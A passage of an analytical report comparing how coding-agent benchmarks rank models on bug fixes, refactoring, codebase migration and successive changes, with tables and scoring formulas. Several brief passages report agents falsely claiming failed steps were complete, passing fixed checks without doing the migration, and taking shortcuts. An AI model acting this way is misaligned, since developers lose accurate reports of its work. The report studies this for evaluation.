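With the higher floor, the top four match GSO's exactly and the correlation is 0.90, so most of the original disagreement came from how heavily SWE-fficiency penalizes a few bad failures.

Two benchmarks can still rank models differently when they use the same scoring rule. When the researchers applied SWE-fficiency's rule to the GSO results, the correlation fell to 0.238. That rule gives a few tasks most of the weight, so each ranking depends on those tasks, which differ between the benchmarks. Neither rule is wrong. A team that would lose a lot from one very slow program might prefer SWE-fficiency's harsher rule, while a team that reviews every change before using it might care more about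 how often the agent matches an expert.

The measurements also add some noise. When the researchers reran the experts' optimisations on four types of cloud machine, only 39 of GSO's 102 tasks and 411 of SWE-fficiency's 498 still met their benchmark's requirements for a valid task in every run.

### New tasks in unfamiliar codebases

*ExpertCrowd-SWE*, the November 2026 benchmark on which seven models scored from 32% to 67%, compares models on tasks whose solutions none of them had been trained on. Vrdoljak and colleagues asked engineers to write change requests for codebases they knew well, and forbade them to reuse bugs already fixed in public. The median request is only 148 words long, but the median reference solution changes 471 lines. The 100 tasks cover 87 open-source projects and 11 languages, and 76 remain private.

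Each grader adds up weighted criteria, most of which are automatic checks of how the program behaves. If the change fails a check the task's author marked as essential, the grader caps the score, for example at 60%. Fourteen tasks also have conditions that reduce the score to zero, such as altering the project's own tests. On one task about cancelling jobs in a queue, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero in all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%.

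SWE-Bench Pro would be the natural benchmark to compare with *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, but a November 2026 leaderboard page from Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, lists only two of the seven models. Their developers report SWE-Bench Pro scores of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 67.7% for Qwen 3.8 Max. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, they score 67.3% and 33.5%. The order is the same on both benchmarks and the gap is wider on *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, but two models are too few to show whether the rankings agree.

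More of the models have scores on DeepSWE. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra took the top two places on both DeepSWE and *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, but the rankings below them differ. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was third on DeepSWE, less than a point behind Opus 5.5, and sixth on *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, almost 35 points behind Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash was 6.4 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE, according to OpenAI's figures, but 6.5 points behind it on *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, where Fable 5.1 did better on 63 tasks and worse on 33.

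Grok 4.6 shows an even larger contrast with the older standard. It ranks fourth on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified leaderboard*, which runs every model in the same scaffold, with 95.6%, 1.4 points behind the leader, but it came last among the seven models on *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, with 32.2%. This is a single example, because the other six aren't among the leaderboard's top twelve, but it shows that a near-perfect score on SWE-bench Verified is no longer much help in predicting how a model will do on harder tasks.

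The benchmarks' tools and scoring could contribute to these differences. DeepSWE gives every model a single command-line tool and grades each task as pass or fail, while *ExpertCrowd-SWE* gives each model the kind of tools its developer trained it to use and awards partial credit. If *ExpertCrowd-SWE* counted only complete solutions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would score 3.0% and Qwen 3.8 Max 1.0%, reversing their order at the bottom of the ranking.

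Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that current models found hard. This gives strong models more room to differ, but the scores understate how often the models would succeed on a typical change request. The selection could also affect the ranking, since choosing tasks that particular models fail puts those models at a disadvantage against models that fail on other tasks.

Even the two leaders, Opus 5.5 and Astra, often did well on different tasks. The correlation between their scores on individual tasks was 0.42. They were at least 40 points apart on 14 of the 100 tasks, with Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and Astra on six. A benchmark with more tasks like those eight would have given Opus 5.5 a clear lead, and one with more like the other six could have put Astra first.

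### Private code

SWE-Bench Pro allows a narrower comparison because its public and private tasks were built the same way from different codebases. Scale AI has 731 public tasks from open-source projects and 276 private tasks from 18 start-up codebases. For the 11 models that Morph listed with scores on both of Scale AI's leaderboards in September 2026, the rank correlation between the two leaderboards is 0.74.

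That figure mixes results from different periods. GPT-5 scored 14.9% on the private set at the benchmark's launch, when it scored about 23% on the public set. The public leaderboard now lists 41.8%, from a later run. Comparing 41.8% with 14.9% makes the drop on private code look much larger than it was under matching conditions.

Four models have results from the same scaffold on both the public and private sets. Muse Spark 1.1 leads both, but GPT-5.4 falls from second on public code to fourth on private code, and Claude Opus 4.6 rises from fourth to second. GPT-5.4 scores 59.1% on public code and 43.4% on private code, while Opus 4.6 scores 51.9% and 47.1%. The margin of error for each private score is about 6 points either way, so Opus 4.6's lead there could be chance. Still, GPT-5.4's clear lead over Opus 4.6 on public code disappeared on private code, so a company with a private codebase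 has reason to be cautious about relying on public rankings.

The order of these two models also varies on the public tasks. Their developers reported 53.4% for Opus 4.6 and 57.7% for GPT-5.4, but when CAIS ran both in one simple scaffold, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%.

### Single functions and whole codebases

Before SWE-bench, developers compared coding models mostly on short problems such as those in HumanEval. Direct comparisons between model rankings on HumanEval and on repository-level repairs are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from *TestGenEval*, a 2024 benchmark in which models write tests for code in real projects.

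*TestGenEval* (2024) compares its results with those from three other benchmarks: HumanEval, MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and TestEval, in which models also write tests. HumanEval had the highest correlation with TestGenEval. TestEval had the lowest, even though its subject was the closest, partly because Gemma 9B failed to follow TestEval's instructions. Still, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B did better on HumanEval than their TestGenEval results would suggest.

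In that period, then, skill at short functions carried over to some work in larger codebases, but the level of performance did not. *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which 11 models did significantly worse at writing whole classes, which combine several functions, than at writing single functions. All these results come from models that developers have since replaced, so they can't show whether short exercises would still rank today's agents correctly.

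A newer comparison suggests that whether models rank the same way depends on what researchers measure within a task. *XREPOTEST* (2026) also has models write tests for existing codebases, and compares the results of 12 models with their scores on SWE-bench Verified. Models with higher SWE-bench scores tended to have a larger share of their tests pass, but the rank correlation between SWE-bench scores and code success rate was only 0.13. Both measures came from the same models, codebases and assignment, so how useful SWE-bench is for choosing an agent to write tests depends on which measure matters more to the buyer.

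### More tasks or more benchmarks

If each benchmark has its own features that favour some models, enlarging one benchmark can't remove that bias. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much using several benchmarks would help. It analysed almost 30,000 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks, ranging from software engineering and competitive programming to web navigation and customer service.

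Their measure of reliability is the share of the variation in models' scores that comes from differences likely to persist on new tasks, benchmarks and scaffolds:

reliability = S / (S + E)

where S is the variance from lasting differences between models and E is the variance from everything else that can change their order. For a fixed total of N tasks, spread evenly over b benchmarks,

E = A + B/b + C/N

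Here A arises because models suit some scaffolds better than others, B because they suit some benchmarks better than others, and C from differences between individual tasks. Adding tasks to one benchmark reduces only C/N. Spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks reduces B/b.

Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of about 0.44 for a ranking from one benchmark and 0.75 for a ranking from all nine with the same number of tasks. Reliability here is the square of the correlation between measured and lasting performance, so the correlation would rise from about 0.66 to 0.87. Adding unlimited similar tasks to a single benchmark would raise reliability by at most about 0.10, because the small number of scaffolds would still limit it.

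These figures are for ranking models across very different kinds of agent work. Coding benchmarks are more alike, so 0.44 may understate how reliably a single one ranks coding ability, and a buyer gains little from adding customer-service tasks. Benchmarks of refactoring or of many successive changes would add more relevant variety than another set of bug fixes.

Combining benchmarks also requires attention to the size of the gaps between models. In OpenAI's table, averaging each model's three places puts Astra first and ties Gemini 3.8 Flash with GPT-5.6 Sol for last. But the average gives equal weight to Gemini's second place on DeepSWE, where it leads third place by 0.1 points, and Fable 5.1's second place on Terminal-Bench, where it leads third place by 3.2 points. Treating models as tied when a benchmark can't separate them would keep gaps as small as Gemini's from deciding the combined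 order.

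## Do the leaders also do best at refactoring and migrating code?

Almost every task in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro requires an agent to change what a program does, by fixing a bug or adding a feature. Programmers also refactor and migrate code. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, for instance by moving duplicated logic into one shared function. Migration means moving code to another language, framework, platform or version, usually with the aim of keeping its behaviour the same.

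Fail-to-pass tests can show that an agent has fixed a bug, but code that needs refactoring already works, so its existing tests pass before the agent starts. An agent that returned the codebase unchanged would get full marks. Adding more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the original program would pass those too. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "blindness".

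Graders therefore also have to check whether the agent made the requested change everywhere it applies and removed any old code the change left behind. They still need tests, because tidying code can break it. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *LintEval* that GPT-5.4-mini removed about 90% of a code checker's warnings from short programs but broke 32% of the programs.

### One refactoring, from request to grade

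One of the 70 refactoring tasks on Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* leaderboard comes from SimpleLogin, an open-source email service. SimpleLogin's code for deleting a customer's internet domain is in a controller, the part of a web application that responds to users' requests. The agent must move this code into a separate utility function and have the controller call it, without changing the behaviour or the test files.

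A script runs the project's tests on the original code and on the agent's version. The agent fails if a test that used to pass now fails, or if its code fails a hidden test written for the new function. Claude Opus 4.5 then checks the change against a list of yes-or-no criteria written by engineers. For this task they include:

- The function `delete_custom_domain` exists in a particular file, and the controller calls it.
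- The function marks the domain as pending deletion and schedules the deletion job.
- The controller no longer contains four imports that it has stopped using.
- The deletion job keeps its original name and parameters.

An agent could write the new function correctly but leave the old code in the controller. Programmers would then have two copies of the deletion logic to maintain. The criteria would detect this duplication even if all the tests passed.

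Like SWE-Bench Pro's hidden tests, they can also reject a valid solution for naming a function something other than `delete_custom_domain`, a name the published prompt doesn't mention. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues report in *SWE Atlas* that 64% of the refactoring tasks explicitly specify such names. Three experts also reviewed every task, and the team dropped any criterion that at least two of them found invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

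### Refactoring scores beside SWE-bench Verified

Raghavendra and colleagues ran eight models in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold whose only tool is the command line. Vals AI used the same scaffold for SWE-bench Verified, so this is the cleanest comparison available, although Scale AI adapted the scaffold's prompt for refactoring.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (place) | SWE Atlas refactoring (place) |
|---|---|---|
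| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.0% (1) | 38.6% (1) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% (2) | 34.0% (3) |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% (3=) | 38.5% (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% (3=) | 29.6% (4) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% (5) | 10.0% (8) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 74.2% (6) | 19.5% (7) |
| GLM-5 | 71.4% (7) | 24.2% (5) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.0% (8) | 21.0% (6) |

The rank correlation across these eight pairs of scores is 0.74, by this report's own calculation. Two unrelated rankings of eight models would agree this closely by chance about one time in forty. The same model leads both lists, and the top four on SWE-bench Verified are also the top four at refactoring.

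The models' scores change far more than their ranking. Every model scores about 40 to 65 points lower on refactoring than on SWE-bench Verified, and much of the drop comes from stricter grading. If only the tests counted, each model would pass 60% to 80% of the refactoring tasks, close to its SWE-bench Verified score. The models usually keep the program working but often leave the refactoring unfinished.

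Gemini 3 Flash changes rank the most, falling from fifth to last. It had done even better in an official SWE-bench run described in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026), where it tied for second with 75.8%, just ahead of Opus 4.6 with 75.6%. At refactoring it completed only a third as many tasks as Opus 4.6, so those scores would have badly misled a buyer who chose it as a near equal. It was relatively stronger at writing tests, scoring 30.3% on SWE Atlas's test-writing tasks, slightly more than GLM-5. The correlation for the other seven models is 0.83.

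Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Scale Labs gives margins of error of 5 to 7 points, but it calculates them as if three runs of the same task were three separate tasks, so the real margins could be up to 1.7 times as wide. The order of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 is therefore uncertain, as is the order of GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. The gap of almost 20 points between Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash is too large to be due to chance.

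The leaderboard also includes newer models, with Claude Fable 5 first at 54.8%. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation with SWE-bench Verified is 0.89. This comparison is less fair because the nine strongest models ran in their developers' own scaffolds, while the four weakest ran in mini-SWE-agent. Opus 4.7 scored 10 points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, than in mini-SWE-agent, so the difference in scaffolds probably widens the gap between the two groups.

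Refactoring scores don't rise in step with SWE-bench Verified scores. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the Verified score rose by 3.8 points and the refactoring score in Claude Code rose by 13.0. Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, the Verified score rose by 6.6 points while the refactoring score fell by 1.9, a drop within the margin of error. Progress in refactoring is clearer over a longer period. *SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4 models went from under 20% to about 45% at refactoring in eight months.

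Only four of the eight models in the table have scores on the public SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard that Deng and colleagues maintain, which is too few for a similar calculation. Among those four, GPT-5.4 ranks first and Gemini 3 Flash last on both benchmarks, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro swap second and third place.

### Larger refactorings in more languages

*SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu et al., 2026) has 170 tasks built from refactorings that programmers made in 70 open-source projects across seven programming languages. The reference solutions change an average of 262 lines across 11.5 files, whereas 86% of those in SWE-bench Verified change a single file. In one task, the agent has to move NASA's F′ flight software to a new set of shared definitions, which means changing 244 files without altering what the software does.

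People rewrote each task description to specify the whole change, and removed tests that were too narrow or checked unstated requirements. The grade depends only on tests. The original programmers updated their tests along with the code, so some tests can detect whether the new structure exists, but there is no separate check for old code left behind.

The agents often stopped too early. The programmers' own solutions changed about 20 files or fewer in 90% of the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 changed about 10 or fewer in 90%. The agents tended to edit the central code but miss other places that depended on it, such as configuration files and calls to a function they had changed, which left the program inconsistent and made it fail its tests.

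Shi and colleagues tested six models in two scaffolds, and the models ranked so differently in each that there is no single ranking to compare with the one on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | ProMax, mini-SWE-agent | ProMax, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.4% | 30.6% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 26.5% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.8% | 21.8% | 41.2% |
| GLM-5 | 71.4% | 22.9% | 36.5% |
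| Qwen 3.5 | 71.2% | 20.6% | 36.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.0% | 26.5% | 32.9% |

The ProMax rankings have a rank correlation with SWE-bench Verified of 0.49 in mini-SWE-agent and 0.29 in OpenHands, again calculated for this report. (This assumes that Qwen 3.5 is the model Vals AI lists as Qwen 3.5 Plus.) The two ProMax rankings correlate with each other at −0.24. With six models, chance could easily produce any of these values, and all six are within 7.4 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified. These results therefore can't show whether the leaders change when refactorings get larger.

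The order also varies between languages. In OpenHands, GPT-5.2 solved 48.3% of the Python tasks and Sonnet 4.6 solved 17.2%, but on TypeScript Sonnet solved 53.6% and GPT-5.2 solved 35.7%. Each language has fewer than 30 tasks, so these results are a better reason to test models on your own language than to choose a particular model.

### Moving a whole codebase

The 20 tasks in SWE Refactor Bench are migrations of entire open-source projects. They include rewriting a C library in Rust, moving a website from the Vue framework to React, and making the SQLite database run on WebAssembly, a portable format for programs. The agent has 6 to 30 hours, and Hong and colleagues grade the result in three stages.

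1. GPT-5.6 Sol reads both versions of the code and judges whether the new technology has really replaced the old.
2. The new version has to reproduce the original's recorded behaviour on every one of a fixed set of checks, about 6,500 per task on average.
3. Six coding agents each spend up to an hour looking for any other difference in behaviour. A difference counts only if the agent supplies a test that passes on the original and fails on the new version.

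Failure at either of the first two stages gives a score of zero. Otherwise,

score = 0.4 + 0.6 × s/6

where s is the number of checking agents that find no difference. A migration that four of the six fail to fault therefore scores 0.8.

Only 28 of the 520 runs passed all three stages. Another 30 passed every fixed check without completing the migration. Five of these were attempts to rewrite cmark, a text-formatting library, in Rust. The agents copied the structure of the C code statement by statement, including its manual memory management, so the new versions lacked the memory safety that was the reason for using Rust.

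Far more often, in 252 runs, the agent completed the migration but broke something. On the Vue website, four models passed 21,768 of 21,769 checks. The original site sends visitors from its root address to one ending in `/#/`, but the new versions didn't, which would break existing bookmarks and shared links.

All eight models also have scores on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows their migration results at the highest effort setting, the only one that every model used.

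| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Migration score, of 100 | Runs passing every fixed check, of 20 | Runs surviving all stages, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 31.0 | 9 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 28.5 | 7 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 93.4% | 19.5 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.0% | 10.5 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.8% | 7.0 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 85.6% | 10.0 | 6 | 2 |
| GLM 5.2 | 82.8% | 6.5 | 3 | 0 |
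| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.6% | 8.5 | 3 | 1 |

The rank correlation between SWE-bench Verified and the migration score is 0.88, by this report's calculation. The scaffolds differ, since the migration runs used Codex for the two GPT models and Claude Code for the rest, and the two benchmarks may have used different versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Scoring each model at its best effort setting instead leaves the top three unchanged but lowers the correlation to 0.74, mainly because Sonnet 5 moves up to fourth. That comparison favours the four models run at five or six settings over the four run at only one.

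The order below them is much less certain. Each setting had one run per task, and a single migration that passes every stage adds five points, which is more than the gap between fourth and eighth place. Even the leader's score is unstable. Opus 5 scored 47.0 at its second-highest effort setting and 31.0 at its highest.

The grading method also affects the order. With only the fixed checks, Qwen 3.8 Max would have come third with six perfect results, ahead of Kimi K3 with five. But the first stage showed that the migration was incomplete in four of Qwen's six perfect results.

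Using language models as graders could also introduce bias. Opus 5 leads the ranking and also runs two of the six checking agents. Those two agents found faults in 40.8% of Opus 5's attempts and 65.0% of other models' attempts. The other four showed a similar pattern (17.1% and 29.1%), so the quality of the work is a better explanation than favouritism. For the first stage, two researchers independently judged 156 runs and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on 140. GPT-5.6 Sol was stricter in 14 of the 16 disagreements.

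### Recognising what needs refactoring

Developers may also want an agent to notice poor structure without a detailed plan. *SmellBench* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to add "code smells" (signs of poor structure, such as duplicated logic) to clean code from seven Python projects, and kept only cases where the worsened code still passed its tests. Other agents then had to improve the code. They were told which files were involved and the type of smell, and in some cases also the functions or classes.

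Most models passed over 80% of the tests, but the best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the scaffold Qwen Code, scored only 50.3 out of 100 for removing the code smells. The language model that graded the work gave the original clean code 96.6. In OpenHands, GPT-5 Mini had a slightly higher test pass rate than Sonnet 4.5 (92.9% versus 91.2%) but scored 5.6 points lower for removing smells.

In *CODETASTE*, Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) compared agents' choices with those of human programmers. They selected 100 large refactorings, which changed 92 files on average, and wrote rules that search the code for patterns the programmers removed or introduced. An agent's score on a task is the share of rules its change satisfies, or zero if the tests show a regression.

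With detailed instructions, GPT-5.2 scored 69.6%. When the prompt named only an area to improve, in 38 characters on average, the model scored 7.9%. Asking it to write a plan first raised this to 15.1%. Some of the remaining changes may still have been good, because a different refactoring from the one the programmers chose could be equally good. But some agents took obvious shortcuts, such as adding a compatibility layer to avoid updating hundreds of import statements.

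Thillen and colleagues observe that their ranking correlates with those of other coding benchmarks. For example, GPT-5.2 ranks above the much weaker Qwen3. But Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified leaderboard includes only three of their five models, and only three of the models tested on SmellBench. That is too few to tell whether either benchmark ranks models in the same order as SWE-bench Verified.

CodeTaste shows that models with similar scores on SWE-bench Verified can differ widely on other work. GPT-5.2 leads MiniMax M2.7 by 2.0 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 39.1 points on CodeTaste's detailed refactorings. Its lead over Sonnet 4.5 grows from 5.8 points to 37.5. GPT-5.2 made targeted edits, while Sonnet 4.5 often ran search-and-replace commands across the whole codebase. GPT-5.2 avoided regressions in 76% of the tasks, compared with 43% for Sonnet 4.5.

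## Do the leaders keep a codebase working through many successive changes?

A bug-fix or refactoring task ends when the agent hands in its change, so it doesn't measure how easy the result is to build on. Suppose an agent has to write a program that searches Python files. It could write Python's rules directly into the search function or keep them in a separate module. Both versions would pass the same tests. The difference appears only when later requests add support for JavaScript and C++, then Go, Rust and Java.

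This series of requests comes from *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), one of several benchmarks from 2026 in which agents repeatedly change the same codebase. Success rates on all of them are far below those on SWE-bench Verified. For someone choosing a model, it matters more whether the models' ranking also changes.

### What multiplication alone would do

A low success rate over a long chain of tasks doesn't by itself show that an agent maintains code poorly. If an agent completes each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes all n steps with probability pⁿ. An agent that succeeds at 95% of single steps would therefore complete a ten-step chain about 60% of the time, and one that succeeds at 90% would complete it about 35% of the time.

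Multiplication therefore lowers the scores and widens a 5-point gap to 25 points, but it doesn't change the ranking, because a higher p always gives a higher pⁿ. It also doesn't change the average success rate per step, so if that average falls when tasks form a chain, the agent's earlier work must be making later steps harder to pass.

### Following a project's history

The tasks in *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follow the real development of 68 Python projects. Each of the 100 tasks has a starting version and a target version, on average 233 days and 71 commits (saved changes) apart. The aim is to make the starting version pass the target version's tests within 20 rounds. Two agents, normally running the same model, share the work in each round:

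1. The "architect" studies the failing tests and the code, and writes up to five requirements in plain language.
2. The "programmer" changes the code to meet them.
3. The benchmark runs the tests, and the changed code becomes the starting point for the next round.

After each round, the normalised change a(c) measures how far the codebase c has come. If n(c) is the number of tests it passes, n₀ the number at the start and n* the number at the target, then

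a(c) = (n(c) − n₀) / (n* − n₀) if n(c) ≥ n₀

a(c) = (n(c) − n₀) / n₀ if n(c) < n₀

A value of 1 means the agents have reached the target, and −1 means they have broken every test that passed at the start. EvoScore is a weighted average over all N rounds:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱ a(cᵢ) / Σ γⁱ, for i = 1 to N

With γ = 1 every round counts equally, and a larger γ gives later rounds more weight. In an invented example, a project passes 80 tests at the start and 100 at the target. The table shows the tests passed after each round, with a(c) in brackets.

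| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | EvoScore, γ = 1 | EvoScore, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 96 (0.8) | 92 (0.6) | 88 (0.4) | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Agent B | 84 (0.2) | 88 (0.4) | 96 (0.8) | 0.47 | 0.60 |

Agent A makes fast progress and then loses some of it, while agent B starts slowly and keeps improving. A leads if all rounds count equally, but B leads if each round counts twice as much as the one before.

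The ranking of the 20 models that Chen and colleagues tested also changed as γ rose. Models from MiniMax, OpenAI and DeepSeek fell, Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose, and Claude models kept their places. The Claude Opus series led throughout. Teams can therefore be fairly confident about which models lead, but the order below them depends on how much a team values early progress over late stability.

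Most models avoided regressions from start to finish in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, did so in more than half. Small risks adding up over many rounds could explain much of this. A model that breaks something in just 7% of rounds would get through 20 rounds without a regression only about a quarter of the time. Strong models also tend to finish in fewer rounds, which gives them fewer chances to break anything and may explain part of the Opus models' advantage.

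The set-up probably makes regressions more common than in real development, because the programmer agent can read the tests but not run them. Developers usually let a coding agent run tests and correct its mistakes.

### The same tasks, separately and in sequence

Researchers need to give agents the same tasks both separately and as successive changes to one codebase to find out whether earlier work makes later steps harder. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with 98 milestones from seven open-source projects in five programming languages. A milestone is a group of commits that together add one piece of functionality. In the separate condition, the agent starts each milestone from the human developers' code. In the continuous condition, it works on a single copy of the project and receives each milestone once it has submitted that milestone's prerequisites.

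The score for each milestone combines two measures:

recall = new tests the agent makes pass / new tests required

precision = (new tests it makes pass + 1) / (new tests it makes pass + old tests it breaks + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either measure is low. For example, an agent that makes 15 of 17 new tests pass scores 0.73 if it breaks 10 old tests and 0.24 if it breaks 100.

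Frontier models scored over 80% on separate milestones, but when they worked through the milestones in sequence, the best score was 38%, by Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenHands. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. These scores are averages over milestones, not the chance of completing all of them, so the drop can't be explained by multiplying small failure rates.

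Some of the drop comes from counting the same damage repeatedly, because a test that stays broken can lower precision at every later milestone. But recall, which counts only new features, also drops. An average score above 80% requires average recall of at least 67%, and no model's recall exceeded 56.3% in the continuous condition. Precision still fell much more than recall as the projects went on, with agents continuing to add features while broken tests accumulated.

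*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark released in November, tested newer models on much longer work. Each of its 69 tasks has 5 to 15 steps, and the agent has two to four hours for each step. One task is to write an interpreter for version 5.1 of the Lua programming language and then update it through four later versions. An agent solves a task only if it passes every step.

| Model | Tasks solved (95% interval) | Steps passed |
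|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% (11.6–25.7) | 56.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% (9.8–26.1) | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% (5.8–15.2) | 40.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% (5.1–15.9) | 37.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% (2.9–12.0) | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6.5% (2.9–10.9) | 35.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.0% (1.1–7.6) | 24.4% |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 2.9% (0.4–6.5) | 22.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.4% (0.0–4.0) | 13.9% |

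All nine models failed 38 of the tasks in all four attempts. Models often fail individual steps, and their results on successive steps aren't independent. If Opus 5.5 had an independent 56.8% chance of passing each step, it would complete the shortest tasks, which have five steps, only 6% of the time. It succeeded in 18.5% of its attempts across all tasks because the steps it passes cluster in the same tasks. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure.

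This clustering could mean that early errors spoil later steps, or that some tasks are hard from beginning to end. Zeng and colleagues didn't run the steps from correct code, so their results can't separate these explanations. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. Opus 5.5 reported a shortcoming in 68% of its failed steps and Fable 5.1 in 52%, while no other model did so in more than 37%. A developer who read about a shortcoming could step in before the next request, but the benchmark doesn't allow this.

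### Broken code or untidy code?

An agent's earlier changes could cause trouble because they don't work, or because they work but are hard to extend. Pan, Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these two causes in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (October 2026), using 100 sequences of three small maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects. Agents did the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. The instructions, agent and hidden tests were the same both times, so task difficulty can't explain a difference in results.

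The experiment covered two models in five scaffolds, with 1,996 pairs of results. Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own changes. If all the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, the success rate fell 14.0 points, from 33.6% to 19.6%. On the first task, where both versions started from identical code, the results differed by 1.8 points in the opposite direction.

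Pan and colleagues then divided the pairs according to whether the agent's own code passed the earlier tests before the new task began.

| Agent's code at the start | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The first row accounts for the whole loss. Agents almost never repaired the failures they inherited, and they also completed the new task 7.6 points less often. When their earlier work passed its tests, they did about as well on their own code as on the developers'.

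In one sequence, an agent had to let a library read a text string as if it were a file. The agent split the string into lines in a way that removed the line endings, and it failed the hidden tests. It solved the next task, which also involved strings, when given the developers' code to start from, but when it continued from its own code, it copied the faulty method and failed.

Code that passes its tests can still make a later task fail. In another sequence, the agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developer defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines the task covered. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. But the project's developers later added code that relied on the shared names, and the third task failed on the agent's version because those names didn't exist. Such cases were too rare to lower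 the average, though a sequence of three tasks, with a median of 17 changed lines each, may be too short for untidy code to cause many failures.

*SlopCodeBench* has longer sequences, with 196 steps across 36 programs that agents write from scratch. It measures structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in very complicated functions. Each function's contribution is

mass = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

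and erosion is the mass of functions with more than ten paths divided by the mass of all functions. Agents' programs averaged 0.68, compared with 0.34 for 473 open-source projects. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' programs and 53% of the human projects. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 let the main function grow from 38 to 240 lines over eight steps without moving any of the repeated code into a helper function.

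An experiment with prompts gives little support for the idea that this untidiness causes later failures. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid bloated code, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps on which it passed every test, old and new, also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex also wrote much cleaner code with this prompt, and neither passed every test on more steps. Over about five steps per program, cleaner structure didn't lead to more working features, though it may still matter to people who read and review the code.

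### Which models change places

Three of these benchmarks let us compare rankings on single tasks with rankings on sequences of tasks. The first two rows below use Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified scores for the single-task rankings. The third uses the experiment by Pan and colleagues, and compares success at new tasks starting from the developers' code with two measures of success starting from the agent's own code. All the rank correlations were calculated for this report.

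| Sequence | Compared with | Systems | ρ if new or partial work counts | ρ if old and new tests must all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Milestone | SWE-bench Verified | 10 models | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| SlopCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified | 9 models | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Pan and colleagues | Same tasks, developers' code | 10 model–scaffold pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 |

In every row, single-task results are a better predictor of whether a model will add the next feature than of whether it will do so without breaking anything else. This suggests that avoiding regressions is partly a separate skill. For example, GPT-5.2-Codex, the coding-specialised version of GPT-5.2, scored only 13.5% on SWE-Milestone, against 23.3% for the general model, and rarely ran tests to check its work. Deng and colleagues conclude that tuning a model for isolated coding tasks may not help with long projects.

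Some of the weaker agreement in the last column is probably noise, because so few results are fully correct. Seven of the nine models in the SlopCodeBench comparison passed every test on between 14 and 21 of the 196 steps, so they are hard to rank. In the third row, the scaffold Agentless came last with both models under every measure, and excluding it lowers the 0.67 to 0.36.

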